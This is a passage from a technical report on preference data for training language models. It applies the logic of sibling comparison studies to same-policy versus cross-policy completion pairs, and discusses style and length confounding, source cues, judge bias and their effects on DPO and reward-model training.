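Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured a split of this kind. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, worded the request in ten ways, and sampled 100 responses for each combination of model and wording. They scored each response's originality automatically and counted its ideas. For originality, the wording accounted for 36% of the variance, the model for 41%, the particular combination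 of model and wording for 12%, and sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4%, 51%, 11% and 34% respectively.

The definition above puts the combination of model and wording into the policy part. With that convention, the shares show how much of the variation each kind of comparison keeps:

| Comparison | Parts that remain | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, different policies | Prompt, policy, sample | 100% | 100% |
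| Same prompt, different policies | Policy, sample | 64% | 96% |
| Same prompt, same policy | Sample | 11% | 34% |

Moving from cross-policy to same-policy pairs thus removes about five-sixths of the remaining variation in originality, but only about two-thirds of it in the number of ideas. Those fractions are also the within-pair correlations, 0.83 and 0.65, among completions of one prompt. So Cho is right that two samples have much in common, though they still differ considerably in the number of ideas. If developers wanted to teach originality and the number of ideas were an unshared confounder, the bias factor from sibling studies would be about 2. This is only an illustration, since nobody labelled these responses for preference.

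The figures also depend on the set-up. The ten "prompts" were wordings of a single task, and real prompts would differ far more in how many words or ideas they call for. The models ranged from a small open one with 12 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, so the part due to policy is probably larger here than in a dataset built from similar models. Policies also differ in how alike their samples are, so some produce pairs that are closer to twins than to ordinary siblings. Haase and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B repeated particular phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of the ideas from GPT 5.1 were unique.

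### Where the two fields use the same formula

Up to this point the link is an analogy. In the statistics of the labels it is an identity.

Many sibling studies record a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a child has asthma. The family model then becomes

P(child j in family i is ill) = σ(a_i + s_ij), with s_ij = bX_ij + gC_ij

where a_i is again the family term, X the exposure and C an unshared confounder. The odds that a child is ill are e^(a_i + s_ij). Now take the families in which exactly one of two siblings is ill. The probability that it is the first one is

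e^(a_i + s_i1) / (e^(a_i + s_i1) + e^(a_i + s_i2)) = σ(s_i1 − s_i2) = σ(b(X_i1 − X_i2) + g(C_i1 − C_i2))

The factor e^(a_i) appears in every term and divides out. Suppose the first sibling's s is 1 and the second's is 0. In a high-risk family with a_i = −1, the two children's risks are 50% and 27%. In a low-risk family with a_i = −4, they are about 5% and 2%. In both families, if only one child is ill, there is a 73% chance that it is the first.

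Replacing "ill" with "preferred" gives the Bradley-Terry model for a score that is a weighted sum of features. Epidemiologists call the method conditional logistic regression. It requires no assumption about the size of the family term, so Sjölander and colleagues point out that it can be used for twins, whose shared factors nobody observes directly.

Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, trace the method to Penrose, who compared siblings in 1934 to separate the effects of parents' ages on the risk of Down syndrome from other family influences. Economists and epidemiologists reinvented it in the 1970s. In between, Bradley and Terry published their model for ranking things by paired comparison. *Ludometrics* (2018), on measuring luck in games, starts from their model and states its equivalence to a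 logistic regression in which each row of data is the difference between two players. Research on preference data sometimes uses such differences directly. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) predicts human and model judgements partly from the differences between two responses in length and unique content.

The regression has no intercept because it doesn't matter which completion is numbered 1. An intercept would measure any advantage of being shown first.

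A sibling study discards every family in which both children are ill or both are healthy, which for a rare disease means nearly all of them. A preference annotator has to pick a winner, so every pair is used, but the labels contain no information about absolute quality.

### Shared factors that do not cancel

The identity describes how the labels depend on the weights b and g. Interpreting those weights as causal requires three further conditions, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out. The recorded label must be the one the annotator would give to that pair. The assignment of pairs to annotators must be unrelated to the annotators' preferences. Every combination of prompt and completions must have some chance of occurring. No dataset could meet the last condition for whole texts, so they replace it with the weaker condition that some set of features determines the reward and every combination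 of those features can occur.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when the second condition fails, using HH-RLHF, whose helpfulness and harmlessness parts have very different prompts. They built training sets of 30,000 examples from a version of the dataset to which other researchers had added synthetic labels for the opposite objective. They varied how often an annotator's objective matched the type of prompt, from half the time to always. The reward models received the objective as an input.

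When objective and prompt type matched in half of the training examples, the simplest reward model predicted 60.0% of labels correctly on mismatched test examples and 60.9% on matched ones. When they matched in all of the training examples, its accuracy fell to 54.9% on mismatched test examples and rose to 64.1% on matched ones. A more elaborate model, trained to keep information about the objective out of its internal representation of the text, did better on mismatched test examples as long as some training examples were mismatched. It scored 58.9%, compared with 55.9% for the simplest model, when nine in ten training examples matched. When all of them matched, its accuracy fell to 53.5%.

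This result is awkward for the sibling analogy. The same annotator judges both completions in a pair with the same objective, but this shared factor does not cancel because it changes how much each feature counts, as the type of task does.

A policy's habits can work in the same way. Suppose annotators think 300 words is ideal for some prompt and score each answer as −((length − 300)/100)². A terse policy produces answers of 150 and 250 words, with scores of −2.25 and −0.25, and the longer one usually wins. A verbose policy produces answers of 350 and 450 words, with scores of −0.25 and −2.25, and the shorter one usually wins. The policy's typical length determines which answer is better, even though the length difference is 100 words in both pairs and comparing answers from the same policy was supposed to cancel out its typical length. A reward model trained only on the terse policy's pairs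 could learn that longer is always better.

### Preference data have no unpaired study

An epidemiologist who distrusts a sibling estimate can compare it with an estimate from the full cohort, because every child has its own birth weight. Preference data usually don't allow such an unpaired analysis, because labels exist only for pairs of completions.

The closest counterpart to a pair of unrelated people is the cross-policy pair, but its completions already share a prompt, so they are more like half-siblings than strangers. Switching to same-policy pairs therefore removes only the confounding that comes from the policy, and the benefit may be smaller than the sibling literature suggests. The correlations in the bias formula also change meaning, because they have to describe how similar two samples from one policy are relative to all completions of the same prompt, as 0.83 and 0.65 do in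 the bottle data.

A few datasets do include a rating for every completion. In PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, up to four models answered the same opening prompt and a participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared answers within a conversation rather than across prompts, to reduce the influence of differences between requests and between raters. Nearly all of these comparisons were cross-policy, so PRISM doesn't supply the missing within-policy contrast either.

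### Sampling randomises texts, not features

Completions avoid one problem with siblings, who usually differ in exposure for a reason that may also affect the outcome. Two samples from one policy differ because the software drew different random numbers, and those numbers can affect the annotator only through the text. So nothing outside the text can make one sample both more accurate and more likely to win.

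But the random numbers select whole texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that analysts can usually randomise which text a person reads, but can't directly set the feature of the text they want to study. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) uses profanity as an example. Randomly assigning social media posts with and without swearing is a proper randomised trial of posts, but if people swear more on some topics than on others, the trial mixes the effect of swearing with the effect of the topic.

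The same happens with two samples from a policy. Which completion is more thorough is random, but thorough answers are usually long. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that few answers are both complete and succinct. Sampling more pairs from the same policy reproduces this correlation more accurately but doesn't remove it.

Having one model write both responses evidently does not separate length from quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers chose between them. The response of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The model had different instructions for each level, so these are not same-policy pairs in the strict sense, and the link between length and quality is probably weaker in ordinary samples.

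Experimenters can separate features by building texts or videos that differ in only one respect, but the results may not apply to anything else. Ben-Michael and Branson cite an experiment on bystanders that used four professionally made videos of a crime, varying the race of the people involved while holding the location and much else fixed. The comparison is clean but covers only four videos. A representative sample applies more widely but includes all the correlations that occur naturally. Same-policy sampling is closer to a representative sample.

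### Style is not an unmeasured confounder

Epidemiologists worry most about confounders that nobody recorded. In preference data, the model in training receives the full text of both completions, so their length and format are recorded. Ben-Michael and Branson say their own setting has no unmeasured confounders, because anything that could confound the comparison is in the texts.

This undermines the simplest version of the sibling prediction. Suppose annotators choose according to σ(bΔX + gΔC), where ΔX is the difference in quality and ΔC the difference in length, and the reward model has exactly this form. With unlimited data, its estimates converge to the true b and g for both same-policy and cross-policy pairs, as long as ΔX and ΔC both vary and are not perfectly correlated, so neither kind of pair enlarges the weight on length.

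Pairing then matters only for precision. When the gaps are small, the variance of the estimate of b is roughly proportional to

1 / ((1 − q²) × variance of ΔX)

where q is the correlation between ΔX and ΔC. With the figures for originality in the bottle data, same-policy pairs would have to be about six times as numerous as cross-policy pairs to give the same precision, if q stayed the same.

Similarly, *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO finds the reward function closest to the true reward among those the language model can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the model can express the true reward, DPO recovers it whatever the weights. If not, the reward it finds depends on which pairs the developer collected, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model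 perfectly.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three completions whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, and raising the probability of the first completion relative to the third always lowers that of the second. If nearly all the data compare the first completion with the third, training correctly favors the first over the third. But this also lowers the probability of the second, which is the best of the three, and the average reward ends up below that of the untrained policy. If most of the data had compared the first and second instead, training would have ranked the second highest. They argue that real language models, even with billions of parameters, still can't express every possible reward function.

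The bias seen in sibling comparisons can therefore return if the model leaves out a feature or represents it badly. Accuracy is a likely candidate, because a reward model can in effect measure an answer's length exactly but often can't check whether its claims are true. This makes its measure of accuracy error-prone, so length may absorb some of the weight that belongs to accuracy. This follows from the algebra of measurement error, but these experiments did not measure the effect.

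Limited data can have a similar effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They then selected training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the differences in the two scores from 0 to 0.9. They trained the reward models on the texts and labels but not the scores. On new pairs like those in training, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On test pairs in which the two qualities favoured different completions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

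The reason is that in few training pairs is one completion better on one quality and worse on the other. If the differences between completions follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the differences in the two qualities. That share is 50% at a correlation of 0, 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this is a statistical problem, since unlimited data would still identify the weights. That may not help a developer with a fixed budget much. A model trained on few such pairs can score well on data similar to its training data while relying on the wrong quality.

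Length and unique content sometimes overlap little enough for a regression to tell them apart, as in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Every predictor there has a variance inflation factor below 2, which means the other predictors explain less than half of its variation.

Holding the whole text fixed doesn't solve the problem either, because whether a post contains profanity is part of the text and then can't vary. Ben-Michael and Branson instead hold fixed a numerical summary of the text, but anything the summary leaves out can still confound the comparison.

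### A taste for length survives every pairing

So far this report has treated length as a proxy for quality, but annotators may simply like long answers. In that case length is a cause of the label, and its weight g is a real effect that same-policy pairs would not remove. With enough of these pairs, a well-specified model would estimate the preference for length accurately and pass it on.

This complicates Cho's account. He regards a rater's fondness for length as spurious and expects comparisons within one model to reduce its influence. They do when the two answers are about equally long, but when the lengths differ, that fondness affects the label just as it would in any other pair.

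The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the lawyers' judgements. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker response in each pair so that it was longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. The better response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the rewriting reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, length accounted for 13.3 of the original 20.3 percentage points above chance, and everything else accounted for 7.0.

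That assumption is doubtful, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. A longer legal analysis may contain more that is useful, and the rewriting may have changed its quality. In the original judgements, the better response won 64.0% of the time when the length gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with no clear trend between. This pattern could arise if lawyers only noticed which response was longer, but not if a response's score rose steadily with every extra word.

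PRISM has better evidence of a taste for length itself. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people and found that length, formatting and refusal language predicted the ratings at least as well as textual measures of the qualities participants had said they valued. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The weight on length also differed between participants in a stable way, though a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate it well for each of them. Length could predict ratings because longer answers were more informative, but if that were the only reason, its weight should not follow people's requests so closely. In a preference pair, one person judges both completions, so the taste is the same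 for both, but it still helps decide which one wins.

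## Does using one policy remove style cues?

Comparing answers from different policies does not remove the style differences that come from the policies, and these confound the comparison if they also predict the label. They predict it best when one model writes every winning answer in a dataset and another writes every losing one. Curci and colleagues worked out how well style alone predicts the label in such a dataset.

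### When one model writes every winner

Let f stand for a style feature, such as bullet points, with f(y) equal to 1 if completion y has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The model that writes the winners uses the feature in a share p_c of its completions, and the model that writes the losers uses it in a share p_r. A classifier has to pick the winner of each pair from f alone. It picks the completion with the feature, and guesses when both have it or neither does. Curci and colleagues prove that it is right with probability

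1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

The classifier's chance of being right on any one pair is 1/2 + (f(winner) − f(loser))/2, which is 1 when only the winner has the feature, 0 when only the loser has it, and 1/2 otherwise. Over the whole dataset, f(winner) averages p_c and f(loser) averages p_r, which gives the formula. The formula uses an absolute value because, if p_r is larger than p_c, the classifier does better by picking the completion without the feature.

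If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, the classifier can be right 70% of the time by checking only for bullet points. A larger dataset doesn't weaken this cue, because every pair compares the same two models.

If one model writes both completions and the labeler ignores f, then p_c = p_r and the accuracy is 1/2, no better than guessing. This holds on every prompt and for every style feature at once, including those nobody has thought to measure.

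The last point matters because averages can hide a cue. Suppose one model puts headings on 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its coding answers, and another model does the reverse. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, both use headings half the time, and the formula gives 1/2. But within either subject, a classifier could be right 80% of the time. A language model in training can distinguish maths from code, so it can use both cues. Two samples from one policy have the same chance of a heading on any given prompt, so they provide no such cue.

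In the dataset that Curci and colleagues analyse, the source of a completion decides whether it wins. When one model writes both completions, a judge has to decide, and if the judge likes bullet points, they will be more common among winners than among losers. The proof also covers this case if p_c and p_r stand for the shares of winners and losers that use bullet points. If a policy uses bullet points half the time and the judge cares about nothing else, the classifier is right 75% of the time with two samples per prompt. If the judge picks the best and the worst of eight samples, it is right 99.6% of the time.

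Real judges use other criteria too, but the problem occurs in practice. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that when a reward model that favors longer responses selects the on-policy pairs, the trained models become wordier.

### What the source cue does to training

Curci and colleagues call their design a "single pair", meaning two different models, not two samples from one model. They ran no same-policy experiment, so their results are direct evidence about the harm a source cue does but only indirect evidence about whether same-policy pairs prevent it.

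They started from a preference dataset with completions from many models and labels from a judge model. They kept its prompts, had pairs of models write new completions, and always treated the larger model's completion as the winner. They then trained several small models with DPO, including OLMo2-1B-SFT, which the dataset was originally designed for. The last column below shows OLMo2-1B-SFT's average change, in percentage points, on four benchmarks of instruction following, truthfulness and maths.

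| Source of winners and losers | Winner is longer | Median extra length of winner (characters) | Benchmark change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B and 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B and 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

The five pairs of models average −0.14, compared with +4.80 for the judged data. Length can't be the main reason, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length cue and training on them gave some of the worst results.

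Other features may have replaced length as a cue. Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features of answers to grade-school maths problems, such as bold text, bullet points and the marks around the final answer, but excluded length. They tested how well a simple classifier could use these features to separate winners from losers. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random winner above a random loser, which is 50% for guessing. The classifier reached 83% for an OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair, which they chose as an extreme example.

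The training results are also consistent with the models learning a shortcut. When trained on completions from a single pair of models, they ranked more of their training pairs correctly than when trained on the judged data, a difference of about 27%, but their benchmark scores barely changed. However, the two datasets differ in both the number of models that wrote the completions and how winners were chosen. A larger model sometimes writes the worse answer, and the size rule then mislabels the pair.

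*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, using three versions of a dataset. In all three, every pair had one completion from the model being trained, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and one from an outside model. After training, the model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when either completion could win, 23.4 when its own completion always won, and 15.9 when its own completion always lost. The last average is below the model's score of 16.9 before this training.

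The source predicts the label equally well in the last two versions, so something else must explain why one is so much worse. He and colleagues point out that when the model's own completions always lose, DPO keeps lowering the probability of the model's outputs. The drop from 29.4 to 23.4 is therefore a better estimate of the harm from the cue, though the quality gaps within pairs may have changed as well. *InCo-DPO* (2025) also reports poor results when outside models supply every winner and the model in training supplies every loser, even though the researchers had discarded the pairs in which a reward model scored the outside answer lower.

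In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train image question-answering models to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They sample all candidate answers from one model with different random seeds. They call this strategy "deconfounded" because the answers share a style and differ mainly in accuracy.

To test this, Yu and colleagues replaced the winning answers with more accurate ones written by people. The share of image descriptions with an invented object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. They suspect that the human text introduced shallow patterns that training picked up. The model got worse even though the winning answers were more accurate, which is hard to explain unless their source had some effect. But the human answers also differed from anything the model would have written, which could be harmful for other reasons.

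### Judges who follow the author

In these experiments, the researchers tied the label to the source on purpose, but the human choices in EmoPrefer show that such a link can also arise unintentionally. That dataset pairs descriptions of video clips by different models. A predictor that uses only the descriptions' lengths and the models' names scores about 66 out of 100, roughly the same as fine-tuned judges that receive the video and sound.

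Yang and colleagues, who audited EmoPrefer, also examined where that score comes from. The seven models' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and choosing the model with the higher win rate agrees with the human choice on 66% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, where people preferred the description from the model with the lower win rate, the fine-tuned judges still chose the other description 63% to 80% of the time. Length was not the main source of the score, since on 310 pairs of similar length the predictor without access to the content scored 64.4 and the judges about 65.

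The judges may be better than their scores suggest, because only one person labelled each pair. Some of the labels that go against the usual winner are probably mistakes, and a good judge would disagree with those too. Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model with separate components for length and for the usual win rate. When they kept only the component for everything else, it scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. They note that this method may discard real quality along with style if better models also have a recognisable style. Same-policy pairs would avoid this problem because the same policy, with a single win rate, would write both descriptions. Yang and colleagues recommend instead that each model win equally often against each rival, because the benchmark is meant to compare models.

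When the judge is itself a language model, it may favour text from related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, one on answers by GPT-4o and the other on answers by Gemini 1.5. They then had each of these teachers judge the two students' answers against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge exceeds its average under both judges. The score was 23.6% when the small model was Mistral and 27.9% when it was Qwen. It was close to zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the bias isn't universal.

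The bias was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. The score was 8.9% with judges from the same series as the teachers and 2.8% with judges from other series of the same families. Style seems to account for much of the effect. In a separate test of GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising their format cut it to 9.8%.

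In a cross-policy pair, this bias acts like a bonus added to the score of one policy's completion. If the bonus is half a point in the Bradley-Terry model, a completion that would otherwise win half the time wins 62% of the time. In a same-policy pair, both completions get the same bonus, so it cancels. This is an inference from the algebra, since Li and colleagues measured the bias on finished models, not on training pairs.

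In one related test, they sampled two responses to each instruction, apparently from the student itself, asked each teacher which was better, and trained the student with DPO on the teacher's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when the student learned from the teacher's own text. Evidently, a teacher can still pass on some of its preferences through labels alone, though much less than through its own text. Part of the decrease may be due to DPO, which usually changes a model less than fine-tuning on full answers does.

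### Safety training on a model's own answers

The largest direct comparison of same-policy and cross-policy pairs concerns safety. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train six models of seven or eight billion parameters. They used the same 10,000 safety prompts each time and varied only where the completions came from and how they chose the winners. They then sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the reply the worst rating for harmfulness. The figures below are averages over the six models.

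| Source of the winner and loser | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Winner from the original dataset, loser from the model in training | 56.5% |
| Winner from a larger open model, loser from the model in training | 54.8% |
| Winner from GPT-4o, loser from the model in training | 53.8% |
| Best and worst answers from a pool of six small models | 28.3% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 25.7% |
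| Best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models | 22.2% |
| Best and worst answers from the model in training | 14.3% |

The model's own answers gave the lowest rate for each of the six models. With 100 requests per model, some of the differences could be chance, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2 7B, but the pattern is too consistent for chance to explain it. By a cruder measure, which looks for keywords in the replies, the pool of eleven models did better than the model's own answers, at 36% against 54%. That measure is hard to trust, though, because for one Mistral model it gives a success rate of 89% where GPT-4o's ratings give 3%.

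Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 general prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the trained models on knowledge and reasoning. Each model's average score varied by at most about two points depending on the source of the pairs. The tests are largely multiple-choice, so a change in how a model writes might not affect its scores.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor safety results to a source cue. When GPT-4o supplied the winners, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier separated winners from losers with almost no overlap. When the model in training supplied both, the loss fell slowly and the two groups overlapped. Across all the datasets and models, attacks succeeded least often when the classifier did moderately well. The researchers suggest that pairs that are very easy to separate let the model learn a shortcut, while pairs that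 are very hard to separate may contain little information about safety.

They then tried to remove the cue by hand, which didn't help much. The attack success rate was 51% with the starting data, 49% after matching the average lengths of winners and losers, 60% after stripping out stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers.

These failures fit two explanations equally well. Same-policy pairs may help because a shared source also removes style cues that Wang and colleagues didn't think of. Or style may matter little, in which case the model's own answers must help for some other reason.

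### Would a larger pool of models do as well?

Developers who want to keep several sources can add more of them instead. Curci and colleagues also prove that if the two models vary from pair to pair, the classifier's accuracy depends on the average gap in the feature between winners and losers. A judge who goes by quality alone will sometimes choose the model that uses more bullet points and sometimes the one that uses fewer. If bullet points are unrelated to quality across the pool, the average gap is zero and the cue disappears, as it does with a single policy. UltraFeedback uses 17 models for this reason.

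Pooling responses from many models doesn't remove style cues when style and quality are correlated across models. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length predicts the label however many models are pooled. Style differences also have to cancel out within each kind of prompt, as the example of headings in maths and coding showed. With a single policy, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so differences between models can't make style predict the label on any kind of prompt.

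EmoPrefer gives a rough idea of how much pooling helps. A predictor that uses only the models' names scores 79.7 on the first version, which has descriptions from two models, and 65.5 on the second, which has descriptions from seven. The comparison is imperfect because the first version contains only pairs on which three annotators agreed, and cleaner labels are easier to predict.

Curci and colleagues tested pooling without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and labelled the higher-tier model as the winner of each pair. Compared with the average single pair, this improved the results for three of the four models they trained. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.00 points instead of 0.82, compared with 3.83 from the judged data. For those three models, pooling closed between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap with the judged data. For the fourth, Mistral 7B,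 the gain fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

These gains may be modest because of the design. A single model no longer writes all the winners, so each style feature predicts the label less well. But the higher tier always wins, so anyone who recognises the two models still knows the label of every pair. If a judge picks the winner instead, recognising the models no longer settles the label, because a weaker model wins whenever it writes the better answer. The safety results of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Training on pools of answers ranked by a reward model led to far fewer successful attacks than using any fixed rule about who wins, although training on the trained model's own answers led to fewer still.

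### One source, or the model's own text?

Same-policy pairs in these experiments nearly always came from the model being trained, so they were also on-policy. That could help on its own, because training on texts a model would hardly ever produce may do little to change the texts it does produce. Sibling studies have no counterpart to this, because researchers don't have to study children from the family they hope to treat.

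*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that on-policy pairs beat cross-policy pairs for some models but not others. If the cancellation of style were the dominant effect, on-policy pairs should win for every model. The study compared on-policy pairs with UltraFeedback's cross-policy pairs, used the same preference model to label both, and measured the length-adjusted win rate against a set of reference answers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, on-policy pairs raised the win rate by 9.5 points and UltraFeedback pairs by 3.1. For Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, on-policy pairs raised it by 5.6 points and UltraFeedback pairs by 12.7. Phi-2, a smaller model, barely changed when trained on UltraFeedback pairs and got slightly worse when trained on pairs of its own answers.

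After one round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr behaved like Llama. A second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, while a second round on UltraFeedback added 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples and later benefits from good examples close to its own distribution. On-policy pairs went from worse to better than UltraFeedback pairs as the model changed. Style cancellation can't explain that shift, because it works the same way in both rounds. The results also reflect the judge's preferences. Two rounds of on-policy training made Llama's answers 29% longer, while two rounds on UltraFeedback made them 10% shorter.

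He and colleagues also compared pure and mixed sources. They kept the distribution of quality gaps the same in every version and did not fix which source wins. Pairs that set the model's own answer against an outside one scored highest. Pairs from several outside models scored 1.4 points lower, and pairs of the model's own answers scored 2.6 points lower, even though they were on-policy. When a judge's labels are no longer tied to source, using a single source may add little on general benchmarks.

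Separating the two explanations requires same-policy pairs from a model other than the one being trained. Yu and colleagues used such pairs, written and labelled by a 12-billion-parameter model, to train four other image models. All four invented fewer objects, and in some cases they improved more than the model that had written the pairs. Pairs from one source can therefore work without being on-policy, at least for this problem. The test didn't include cross-policy pairs, so it doesn't show whether using a single source helped.

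In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared on-policy pairs with foreign ones. They trained EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own answers and, separately, on pairs from aya-3B, a smaller model. A reward model picked both sets of pairs from 64 samples per prompt. They conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but when they trained on all seven languages together, the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's own pairs and 0.2 with aya's, and aya's pairs did better in Danish and Italian. Aya's pairs also had a handicap besides being foreign, because Zhang and colleagues sampled aya at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7, which makes its answers more alike and leaves smaller differences to learn from.

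Another part of their experiment gives more evidence about style. They also trained EuroLLM to imitate only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, with no losing answer for comparison. When the answers were EuroLLM's own, the average score across the seven languages stayed the same. When they were aya's, it fell by 6.8 points, even though training that contrasted aya's winning answers with its other answers had done almost no damage.

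The sibling argument predicts this result. Imitation passes on everything about the foreign model, including its weaknesses and habits, while comparison passes on only what distinguishes one of its answers from another. The evidence is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times higher for imitation than for DPO, and DPO also keeps the model close to its starting point. Some of the damage may therefore come from stronger training rather than the lack of comparison.

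None of these experiments compares same-policy pairs from one foreign model with cross-policy pairs from different foreign models, using the same prompts, the same judge and similar quality gaps. In such a comparison, neither kind of pair would contain text from the model being trained, so being on-policy could not explain a difference in results. If shared style accounts for much of the benefit of same-policy pairs, the pairs from a single foreign model should give better training results.

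## Do the remaining style differences count for more?

When both completions come from one policy, their source can't be used to predict which one is preferred, but length and format still vary from sample to sample. In sibling studies, the differences that remain within pairs can cause more bias than they would between unrelated people. Whether that happens with completions depends on how much of the variation in style, and how much of the variation in quality, comes from the choice of policy.

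### The bias ratio for completions

Take all the completions that a pool of models might write for one prompt. Let ρ_s be the share of the variance in a style cue, such as length, that lies between policies, and let ρ_q be the same share for quality. These shares measure how alike two samples from one policy are, so they replace the within-pair correlations in the sibling formula. If an analyst estimates how much annotators value quality and ignores length, switching from cross-policy to same-policy pairs multiplies the bias from length by

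(1 − ρ_s)/(1 − ρ_q)

Suppose the models have distinctive styles but similar ability, with ρ_s = 0.8 and ρ_q = 0.3. Same-policy pairs keep 20% of the variance in length and 70% of the variance in quality, so the bias falls to about 0.29 (0.2/0.7) of its former size. Now suppose the models write answers of similar length but differ widely in ability, with ρ_s = 0.2 and ρ_q = 0.6. Same-policy pairs then keep 80% of the variance in length but only 40% of the variance in quality, and the bias doubles.

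The sibling formula therefore predicts that using one policy helps when models differ more in style than in quality, and hurts when the reverse is true.

This assumes that an extra 100 words comes with the same gain in quality whether the comparison is between two models or between two samples from one model, which may be wrong. Of the 12 models in the plastic-bottle experiment by Haase and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest ideas, about 14 per response, but they were the most original. Two samples from Gemini might not show the same trade-off.

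If style and quality instead have the same correlation within one policy as across the pool, the factor is the square root of the ratio, which is 0.53 and 1.41 in the two cases. The direction is the same but the effect is smaller. If style and quality are unrelated among samples from one policy, same-policy pairs remove the bias completely, whatever the shares.

### When the reward model can see the length

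The ratio applies to an analyst who ignores length. A reward model has access to length, and if longer answers tend to be better, it will use length to make up for the aspects of quality it can't detect.

Suppose annotators choose by quality alone, quality rises on average by k for each unit of length, and the model perceives quality with a random error of variance E. In a linear approximation, the weight on length as a fraction of the weight on perceived quality is

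kE/(V_q − k²V_s)

where V_q and V_s are the variances of quality and length among the completions compared. The table uses invented values of k = 0.4 and E = 0.5, with both variances set to 1 for cross-policy pairs.

| Pairs | Bias if the analyst ignores length (cross-policy = 1) | Weight on length relative to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-policy | 1 | 24% |
| Same-policy, models differ mainly in style | 0.29 | 30% |
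| Same-policy, models differ mainly in quality | 2 | 74% |

Same-policy pairs still do worst when models differ mainly in quality, but they no longer help when models differ mainly in style. The denominator is the variance in quality that length doesn't explain, and fixing the policy can only reduce that variance. So on these assumptions, same-policy pairs never lower the relative weight on length.

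Two things could change that. A reward model might misjudge all of one policy's answers in the same way, and that error would cancel within a same-policy pair. The formula also leaves out any link between source and label, such as a judge who favours a particular model. Removing that link is the main benefit of using one policy, and it has to outweigh any added influence of length. All of this is inferred from algebra and has not been measured on preference data.

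### Estimating the two shares

To use the ratio, a developer needs the variance of length and of quality, within and between models, for the same set of completions. No known study reports these variances for length and reward scores.

The bottle data come closest. Policies account for 0.65 of the variance in the number of ideas and 0.83 of the variance in originality, which gives a factor of about 2 and suggests that pairing hurts. But Haase and colleagues scored each response's originality as the average over its ideas, and responses had a mean of about 48 ideas. Averaging reduces the chance variation between ideas, so two responses from one model look more alike than two of its ideas would.

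A rough check is to assume that all the sampling variation in originality came from independent ideas. For responses with a single idea, the sampling variance would then be 48 times as large, and the policy's share would fall from 0.83 to about 0.1. If the style cue's share stayed at 0.65, the factor would drop from 2 to 0.4, and pairing would help. The direction of the only available estimate therefore depends on whether quality is a property of single ideas or of whole responses.

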